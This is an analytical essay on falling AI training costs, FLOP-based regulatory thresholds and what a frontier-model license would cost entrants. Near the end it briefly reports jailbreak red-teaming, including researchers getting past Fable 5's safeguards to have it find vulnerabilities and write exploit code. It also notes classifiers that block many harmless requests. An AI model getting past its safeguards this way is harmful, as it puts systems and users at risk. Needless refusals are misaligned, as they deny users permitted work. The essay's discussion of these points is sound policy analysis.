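If the cost falls *r*-fold each year, a hundredfold fall takes log(100)/log(*r*) years. Cheaper chips shorten that time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years. The table shows how long the cost of a $100 million capability takes to fall to $1 million, with and without cheaper chips.

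| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Better methods alone | Better methods and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 7.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 2.8-fold | Middle of the 2024 estimate | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | Middle of the 2025 estimate | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's range | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
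| 60-fold | High end of MIRI's range | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

The dispute over rates makes only a modest difference to this question. Sixtyfold rather than sixfold progress brings the $1 million date forward by only a year and a half. If methods stopped improving altogether, cheaper chips alone would take about 13 years to bring the cost down to $1 million.

The last column assumes that better chips lower buyers' costs. They may not during a shortage, and in late 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for computing on short notice. The table also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out costs such as salaries, which don't halve every eight months.

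### Scharre's projection so far

At Scharre's rate, a capability that cost $150 million in March 2024 would cost $1 million by late 2027. There is already enough evidence to check that rate.

The best comparison is between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later at a reported training cost of about $5.6 million. Altman put GPT-4's cost at about $100 million, which may include experiments. Scharre put final runs at that time in the tens of millions of dollars. If GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, the price fell about sevenfold in 21 months, or threefold a year. If it cost $100 million, the price fell eighteenfold, or about fivefold a year. Scharre's estimate of fourfold a year lies between the two. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so the cost of a given capability probably fell faster than these figures suggest.

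Older cases show similar declines. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year. They also report that the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 in 2022 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

No equally clean comparison exists for 2025 and 2026, because developers have little reason to train a new model only as good as an old one. But so far the projection looks about right, and perhaps slightly conservative.

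Scharre was much less accurate about how far behind some followers would be. Scharre predicted that firms cut off from better chips by export controls would match frontier models two to three years late if new methods stayed widely available. By early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by about three months. Chinese firms never lost all access to good chips, which explains some of the error. They have also been able to learn from American models' answers, which a forecast based on chips and published methods would miss.

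### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had until then been guessing how much compute went into Claude models, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

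The total includes post-training, and many of the models used "considerably less", according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least three times what he now thinks likely. He also pointed out that the claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, such as Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

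IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar statement made the same day by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot see their data. If he is right, Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to what other firms would need.

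These numbers are far below the trend of a few years ago. Scharre reported that the compute for the largest models was doubling every seven months. If that pace had continued from GPT-4's release, a frontier run in September 2026 would have used 64 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 used more than 10^25 FLOP, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much.

McCandlish called compute an important foundation of AI research, and Kaplan described it as perhaps the most important resource. AI companies' spending supports this view. Performing 10^26 FLOP on H100s rented at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, and Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about seventy times that. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, according to You.

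A company can spend more every year while its individual training runs stay fairly small, because its experiments find ways to keep them small. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the licensing dispute. A final run at or near the frontier can cost less than many people assumed, which weakens the claim that nobody else could pay for one. But, as with DeepSeek's V3, the price of the final run leaves out the research that made it possible. Small runs also matter for laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold.

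The disclosure may also mean that the rates in the previous tables are too low. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress have to use outside estimates of a model's compute when its developer keeps the figure secret. If those estimates were too high for recent models, the models were more efficient than they seemed, and the compute needed for a given capability has been falling faster than the tables show.

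### Who gains when training gets more efficient

A better training method helps small and large firms at the same time. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so developers who were already training models get better ones too.

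In the paper's illustration, a large investor trying to lead, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic group with very little money all want some "Capability X", and their budgets stay constant. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company, and finally the individual or academic group. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, so all three have access to Capability X but their order hasn't changed.

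In reality the leaders also raise their budgets, which widens the gap, as in the earlier example of the firm with $10 million. They can hire the people most likely to find new methods, and then keep those methods secret. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and their own teams probably get those chips earlier and at a lower price than outside customers do.

The argument that a license would block later entrants depends on the access effect, in which falling costs let more developers reach a given capability. Defenders of licensing can answer with the performance effect, in which leading developers use the same efficiency gains to build better models, so later entrants would still be selling less capable ones. Whether the absence of those entrants matters depends on whether customers need the most capable models.

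For some work, improving a model eventually stops making it more useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, citing software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, the leaders gain little from further efficiency while the followers keep catching up. If sorting invoices or answering routine customer questions has such a ceiling, a firm with a less advanced model can compete for that business on equal terms, and a license that kept it out would hurt customers.

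Elsewhere, a small lead is worth a lot. A trading firm makes money by being slightly faster or more accurate than others, and a lawyer's client wants to beat the other side's argument. Customers like these will pay for the best model, so an entrant a year behind puts little pressure on its price. When a new capability first appears, only the largest investors may be able to supply it for a while, possibly with no competition.

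Falling training costs also don't make it easier for customers to switch models. When the paper appeared in 2023, Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which could keep customers from leaving even after a competitor caught up.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculations so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small training runs as on large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important methods.

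Researchers removed recent improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, an older language model design, cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total stayed below 100. A 2024 study had estimated progress from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

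To find the rest, they trained models of several sizes and compared how quickly each design improved with more compute. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, gained a larger advantage over the LSTM as the runs grew. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for balancing model size against training data, also saves more compute on larger runs.

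Extended to the larger training runs of 2023, their results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute much more than it has helped small ones.

The 3,360 figure comes from extending trends far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters. The researchers note that the result is sensitive to how well an LSTM improves with scale, which few people have studied. Their evidence also stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress.

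Even if the finding is right, it applies less to well-funded entrants than to universities and hobbyists. The 2023 training runs in the calculation used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A firm with $1 million can rent enough H100s for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than fifty times as much. That is well above the scale at which using a transformer becomes worthwhile.

A follower may still have trouble finding the next method whose savings grow with scale. If an idea saves little in a small experiment but a great deal in a run of 10^26 FLOP, it will look unimpressive to anyone who can afford only the small experiment. Frontier developers can test it at a size where the benefit shows. A follower may have to wait until someone publishes it or it leaks.

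The finding also makes long forecasts less certain. Even if costs fall sixfold a year on large runs, they may not keep falling at that rate until the same capability costs $1 million, because some of the savings might disappear as the runs get smaller. The switch to the transformer is also part of why training is affordable now, but a firm that starts in 2026 already uses one and can't get that gain again.

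### How followers get the leaders' gains

Scharre's projection assumed that new methods would stay widely available, but frontier developers have become much more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected unpublished methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and other teams discovering them independently.

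Distillation is another route, since it lets a follower benefit from the leader's research without learning the methods. It also makes algorithmic progress hard to measure, since the follower's total doesn't include the compute for the leading model. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason. In a post about how AI might develop by 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to disrupt what it called China's distillation attacks. If policymakers succeeded, some followers would fall further behind or have to spend more on their own research.

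A capability spreads most completely when a model that has it is released with open weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag as the number of days between a proprietary model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI usually estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes. Mozilla estimated a similar lag, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in less than a year, though trends over such short periods often don't last.

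The gap is wider for some skills, including cybersecurity, one of the abilities that lead governments to consider a license. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' cybersecurity abilities for Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

All these lags depend on which tests people use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for the whole history of AI, because each benchmark reflects what people cared about at the time. They are still impressed by the newest open models. They think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

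A short lag doesn't prove that training has become cheap. If the cost of a capability falls fourfold a year, it falls by only about 30% in 93 days. Moonshot could not have relied on waiting for training to get cheaper, so it must have spent heavily, used good methods of its own, learned from other companies' models, or combined these.

Once the weights are public, Moonshot's costs hardly matter to a firm that only wants to use or adapt the model. A public release can come within months, while training the same capability from scratch would take years to become a hundred times cheaper. But a release requires a developer that can afford to follow the frontier closely and is willing to give its model away.

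## How many developers a fixed threshold catches as costs fall

The cost of reaching a fixed FLOP threshold falls only as fast as the price of computing. Performing 10^26 operations on rented H100s costs about $140 million today, and will cost about $35 million in four years if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years. The cost of matching a given capability falls much faster. If the compute required falls by a factor of 2.8 to 6 each year, then in four years a firm could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using between 1/60 and 1/1,300 as many, far below the threshold.

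This weakens the case that a license blocks later entrants, at least while legislators don't change a FLOP threshold. A firm that only wants to match today's models will soon be able to do so without a license. Most firms that cross the threshold will be trying to keep up with the frontier, and their number depends on how large training runs become and how many developers can pay for them.

### The thresholds so far

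Legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen one of two figures:

| Rule | Threshold | What it required above the threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
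| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | A license to export the weights of some closed models | The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |

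The American bills took their high thresholds from Biden's order, according to CSIS. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators there can also designate a smaller model if they think it poses a systemic risk, so a European entrant below the threshold can't be certain that it is exempt.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the broader SB 1047. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, still thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047.

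Unlike its FLOP test, SB 1047's $100 million test would have exempted larger training runs as chips got cheaper. The bill valued computing at market prices for cloud services. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would meet both tests today. In two years the same run might cost only $70 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. A dollar threshold would also exempt a firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

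The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matters a lot to an entrant. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on rented H100s. Denain and Wu found that final runs take between 10% and 23% of a firm's R&D compute spending. If that range holds, a firm that makes one such run a year needs roughly $60 million to $140 million for all its R&D compute, which is about what MiniMax spent. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives $600 million to $1.4 billion, which only a few new firms have been able to raise.

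### How many models will cross them

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above each threshold through 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

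They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% range in parentheses:

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

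The number of new models above a fixed threshold also grows each year. In the median forecast, about 17 models cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within the 90% ranges. This is a fairly weak test because they built the simulation with data from the same years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. The researchers projected how much developers would invest in hardware for that run, how much computing power the investment would buy, and how long the run would last. They then estimated how many other models developers would release and how close these would come to the largest in training compute.

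If past trends continued, about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. Epoch's researchers also modeled a more extreme scenario in each direction. In the low one, AI progress disappoints investors, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep up. In the high one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year come close to the frontier. Even in the low scenario, 61 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 528 in the high one.

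The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, at 24 and about 30. But both draw on Epoch's database of notable models, so they could share its errors. The database misses many smaller models. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough to include. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP may be well behind the frontier, and the forecasts could then be too low because the database would miss many models of that size.

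Kumar and Manning also list reasons why a law might cover fewer models than they counted. European and American rules would not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose models. Some developers might not release a model in a place that regulates it.

### From models to developers

One company can release several models above a threshold, so 81 models could come from far fewer than 81 developers. Neither forecast gives a number of developers. Belfield expected a company to make one or two frontier runs a year, and its smaller models can also exceed a fixed threshold. For a rough conversion from models to developers, suppose that each developer above the threshold trains two to four such models a year.

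The 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would then come from four to nine developers, and the 34 in 2028 would come from nine to 17 developers. A license at that threshold would apply to roughly twice as many developers in 2028 as in 2026. Above 10^25 FLOP, the median forecast implies eight to 16 developers in 2026 and 12 to 24 in 2028. These numbers are small, but four to eight more competitors would matter a great deal in an industry that now has five to ten.

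The growth could come entirely from incumbents training more models each, but Kumar and Manning give a reason to expect newcomers. In their simulation, the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest run limits how many developers can do a run of that size. At most two can if the largest run uses half of the total, and at most 20 can if it uses 5%. They expected the share to be fairly low in future, pointing to newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then, so newcomers don't always stay at the frontier.

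More models also mean more work for the regulator, whoever releases them. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain a government's capacity to monitor developers. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and impose fewer requirements on less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules. If a licensing regulator did neither, an entrant could have to wait behind dozens of applications from incumbents.

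### Whether the forecasts are too high

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train suggests that the forecasts are too high, though it is unclear by how much. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of computing would go to training released models. On rented H100s, five runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million, or 8% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Its largest models may have used much more than 10^26 FLOP each, but experiments probably took most of the R&D compute. If other developers also spend a growing share on experiments, fewer models will cross the threshold than in the simulation.

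If every model used a tenth of the training compute forecast, 27 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 instead of 81, because 27 are forecast to exceed 10^27. That is close to the 24 that Kumar and Manning expected at the end of 2026, so a tenfold overestimate would delay the growth by about two years. A threefold overestimate would delay it by about one. Even with the tenfold overestimate, about 80 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

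The disclosure covers only xAI, and other companies may also have passed 10^26 FLOP without saying so. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is the lower half of Kumar and Manning's range, between 12 and 24.

The disclosure implies that a fixed FLOP threshold can favor an experienced incumbent, even though it counts everyone's operations the same way. For competition, this matters more than a lower count. If the United States had required a license for each model above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, most of Anthropic's releases would not have needed one, including some that advanced the frontier. A less efficient competitor could have needed approval for a model that was no better. An entrant is more likely to be in that position because it hasn't had years of experiments to improve its methods.

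This advantage would be smaller if licensing applied to companies, so that a single model above the threshold would bring all of Anthropic, for example, under the rules.

### Two reasons to move the threshold, in opposite directions

*Certified Safe* describes a dilemma for any regulator with a fixed threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more firms cross the threshold, so the regulator has to raise it to keep new firms exempt. But as methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute, so the regulator has to lower it to keep covering those models.

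The two goals can soon require very different thresholds. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 because models of that size have a dangerous capability. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the regulator would have to raise it to about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028 to keep the total number of models above it roughly the same. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability fell sixfold a year, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by then to keep catching models with that capability. The two thresholds would be about 360 times apart. If the compute needed fell only 2.8-fold a year, they would be about 80 times apart.

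At the lower threshold, a training run would cost about $2 million. A license for models of that size would apply to startups and perhaps universities, for which the capital barrier would have almost disappeared. The opponents' fear about later entrants would then come true even with a FLOP threshold, because the regulator would have lowered the threshold as the same capability came to require less compute.

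California is already considering developers below its threshold. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, "all" would mean the standards had no threshold. These are only recommendations, and they call for mandatory standards and oversight rather than a license, but they point toward covering more firms.

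On the forum LessWrong, backslashN used Anthropic's disclosure to draw a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such plan would let researchers publish better training methods because it assumes governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to do so, or may be soon.

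Jurisdictions also differ in who can change the threshold. Kumar and Manning note that European regulators can change theirs in either direction. In California, only the legislature can amend SB 53. The California Department of Technology must report its recommendations to the legislature, according to its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An entrant planning a training run two years ahead has to guess what the legislature will do with those recommendations.

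### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic (2026) proposed a solution to this problem in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP but cover only large developers, those with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and says that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

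The proposal fits what Anthropic disclosed six months later about its models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably catch many of the Claude models that 10^26 would miss, though Anthropic hasn't published exact figures.

For entrants, the money tests matter more than the lower FLOP figure. Anthropic's proposal would exempt a firm that spent $300 million a year on research and earned little, even if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act, which has no such test, would cover the same firm. But a new lab that raised $2 billion and spent most of it on research within a year would fall under Anthropic's proposal before it had any customers. The exemption would spare small firms the obligations, but it would also let one build a dangerous model without meeting them.

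Anthropic's framework would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators, but not to get a license or wait for government approval before releasing a model. It lists several options for blocking unsafe models, one of which would let an agency prohibit further releases by a developer that had broken the rules. If Congress attached a license to the same criteria, the lower FLOP threshold would bring in more models from the largest companies but few additional firms.

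### Building on someone else's model

A startup that adapts an open-weight model does only part of the training itself, so a law has to specify whose computing counts. If a regulator counted all the computing behind a model, a startup could cross the threshold by spending a few thousand dollars adapting a large model that someone else had trained. If the regulator counted only the startup's own computing, the startup could release a model near the frontier without coming close to the threshold.

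Lawmakers have tried several compromises. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training and later modifications when it defines a frontier model, but a firm becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. SB 1047 would have treated an adapted version of a covered model as a new covered model if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

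Suppose two startups adapt the same open-weight model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The first adds 10^25 FLOP of its own, for about $14 million, and the second adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $70 million. The rules would treat them as follows:

| What counts | Startup that adds 10^25 FLOP | Startup that adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All computing behind the model, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
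| Own computing above a third of the original (European guidelines) | Not covered | Covered |
| Own computing of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million (SB 1047) | Not covered | Covered |
| Own computing above 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | Not covered | Not covered |

For entrants, this choice could matter as much as the threshold itself. Adapting an open-weight model is the cheapest way to get close to the frontier, and under most of these rules a startup could still do that without a license. But a strict count of all computing would prevent any startup that could not get a license from doing so.

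As open-weight models grow, the European one-third rule lets startups add more compute to them without being covered. A startup that adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP to the model in the example is covered, but it would not be if the original had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This is odd because the startup would probably have a more capable model and fewer duties in the second case, although the original developer might still be responsible for the underlying model.

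Distillation complicates the count further, since the follower doesn't need the larger model's weights. The EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate artificial training data toward its threshold. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model would itself have counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. But the bill's obligations applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, so a startup whose only frontier model was a cheap distilled one would have been exempt.

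The forecasts leave out most adapted versions of models. For example, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. Kumar and Manning note that rules might also apply to companies that modify a model, such as by adding software around it. A law that counted each adapted version separately could cover many more models than forecast, and many more small firms.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds know that compute is a rough guide to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute to find models that deserve a closer look. A developer above the threshold might have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would help determine what precautions the model needs. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Kumar and Manning accept this defense because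 training compute tends to rise with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs.

The alternatives also have problems. A capability test cannot be used before training. Pretraining loss, another alternative, measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Unlike a count of operations, it takes better methods into account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use it to set common limits on their own progress.

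Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a threshold. A regulator would also need every developer to measure loss on the same text. For now, compute is probably the least bad measure that a developer can know before training starts.

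A compute threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and how much these mistakes matter depends on what the threshold triggers. The developer of a harmless model only has to fill in a form if the threshold triggers notification, but has to wait for approval if it triggers a license requirement, and a new entrant may run out of money while waiting. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore supports a compute threshold for notification and testing much better than one for a license.

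A license for release could use the filter as intended. Every model above the threshold would get a quick test, and only those with dangerous capabilities would need full approval, so an entrant with a harmless model would lose little time. A license for training can't work this way, because the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test.

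## What approval would cost an entrant in money, time and uncertainty

The entry model above assumed that a license would cost $20 million and take three months to get. Both figures were illustrative, and nobody can check them directly because the United States has no frontier license. Some indirect evidence comes from existing laws, which already require part of the safety work that a license would probably require, and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of how they tested and protected the models they launched in June 2026. The federal government also delayed both companies' models that month, before it had finished writing its rules for reviewing models.

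### What the money would pay for

California's SB 53 requires some of the paperwork that a license would, but companies don't need approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims. California still has to settle how detailed a company's safety plan should be. This will greatly affect the cost, because a short statement of principles is cheap to produce, while a plan that outsiders can check line by line may keep a team busy for months.

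The full cost of complying with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's rules would overstate the cost a license adds. A developer that already meets those rules would pay only for the license's additional requirements. Companies would also do some safety work without any law, because customers expect it and accidents are expensive.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It used its own models to attack GPT-5.6 in search of universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards on many kinds of request. At the A100 prices that Narayanan and Kapoor used in 2023, that much computing would cost about $1 million to $3 million. Training Grok 4 probably cost more than 150 times as much.

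Staff are likely to cost an entrant more than computing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its own teams, the American and British governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards.

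Neither company's account includes headcount or total cost, so any figure for an entrant is guesswork. Suppose a new lab needs 30 specialists in testing, security and compliance at $500,000 each, $3 million of computing, and $2 million for outside testers and lawyers. That comes to $20 million a year. The total depends mostly on the number of specialists. It would be $10 million with 10 specialists and $55 million with 100.

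Much of this cost is fixed. A lab has to write a safety plan, build a set of tests and learn what the regulator wants, however few customers it has. The table compares $20 million with what some developers spend on computing in a year:

| Developer | Computing budget for a year | $20 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 14% |
| A new lab with $1 billion a year to spend | $1 billion | 2% |
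| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion | 0.05% |

The figures for MiniMax and OpenAI cover only R&D compute, while Anthropic's also includes compute used to serve customers. Even so, the same license would be a serious expense for a firm like MiniMax and a trivial one for Anthropic. A cost of 2% is unlikely by itself to deter a lab that can afford to try to build a frontier model.

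Protection against theft is probably also a mostly fixed cost, because a thief wants the same file whether the developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. The amount depends on which thieves the regulator expects the developer to stop, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out an ordinary criminal.

Other costs grow with usage. As OpenAI's GPT-5.6 writes an answer, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for signs of misuse. In risky cases, GPT-5.6 may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. A firm with few users would spend little on running such checks, but it would still have to build them.

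Safeguards can also drive customers away. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable to study jailbreaks, which it says "carries real costs for us with customers". It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. An entrant trying to win programmers away from a familiar product may find it harder to explain why its own refuses ordinary work.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

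President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for frontier developers to engage with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A clause quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bars the use of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

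The process starts with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others were to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and similar tasks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before the public.

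The government can have early access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House's May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The trusted partners get the model only after the government's early access, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't check for itself whether its model is covered, as it could with a FLOP threshold. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it can find out only by approaching the government. An entrant therefore has to start the process to learn whether it needs to. Reddy writes that labs could make the framework irrelevant by declining to participate, but thinks the events of the following weeks made that unlikely.

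### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the government directed the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

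The letter gave no specifics about the danger. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several weaker models already on the market could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government withdrew a model over an ability that customers of Anthropic's competitors already had.

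Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

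A day after Mythos's partial return, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had to take to satisfy the government. The new classifier was presumably one of them. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside government testers, dedicated teams for the government's priorities and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

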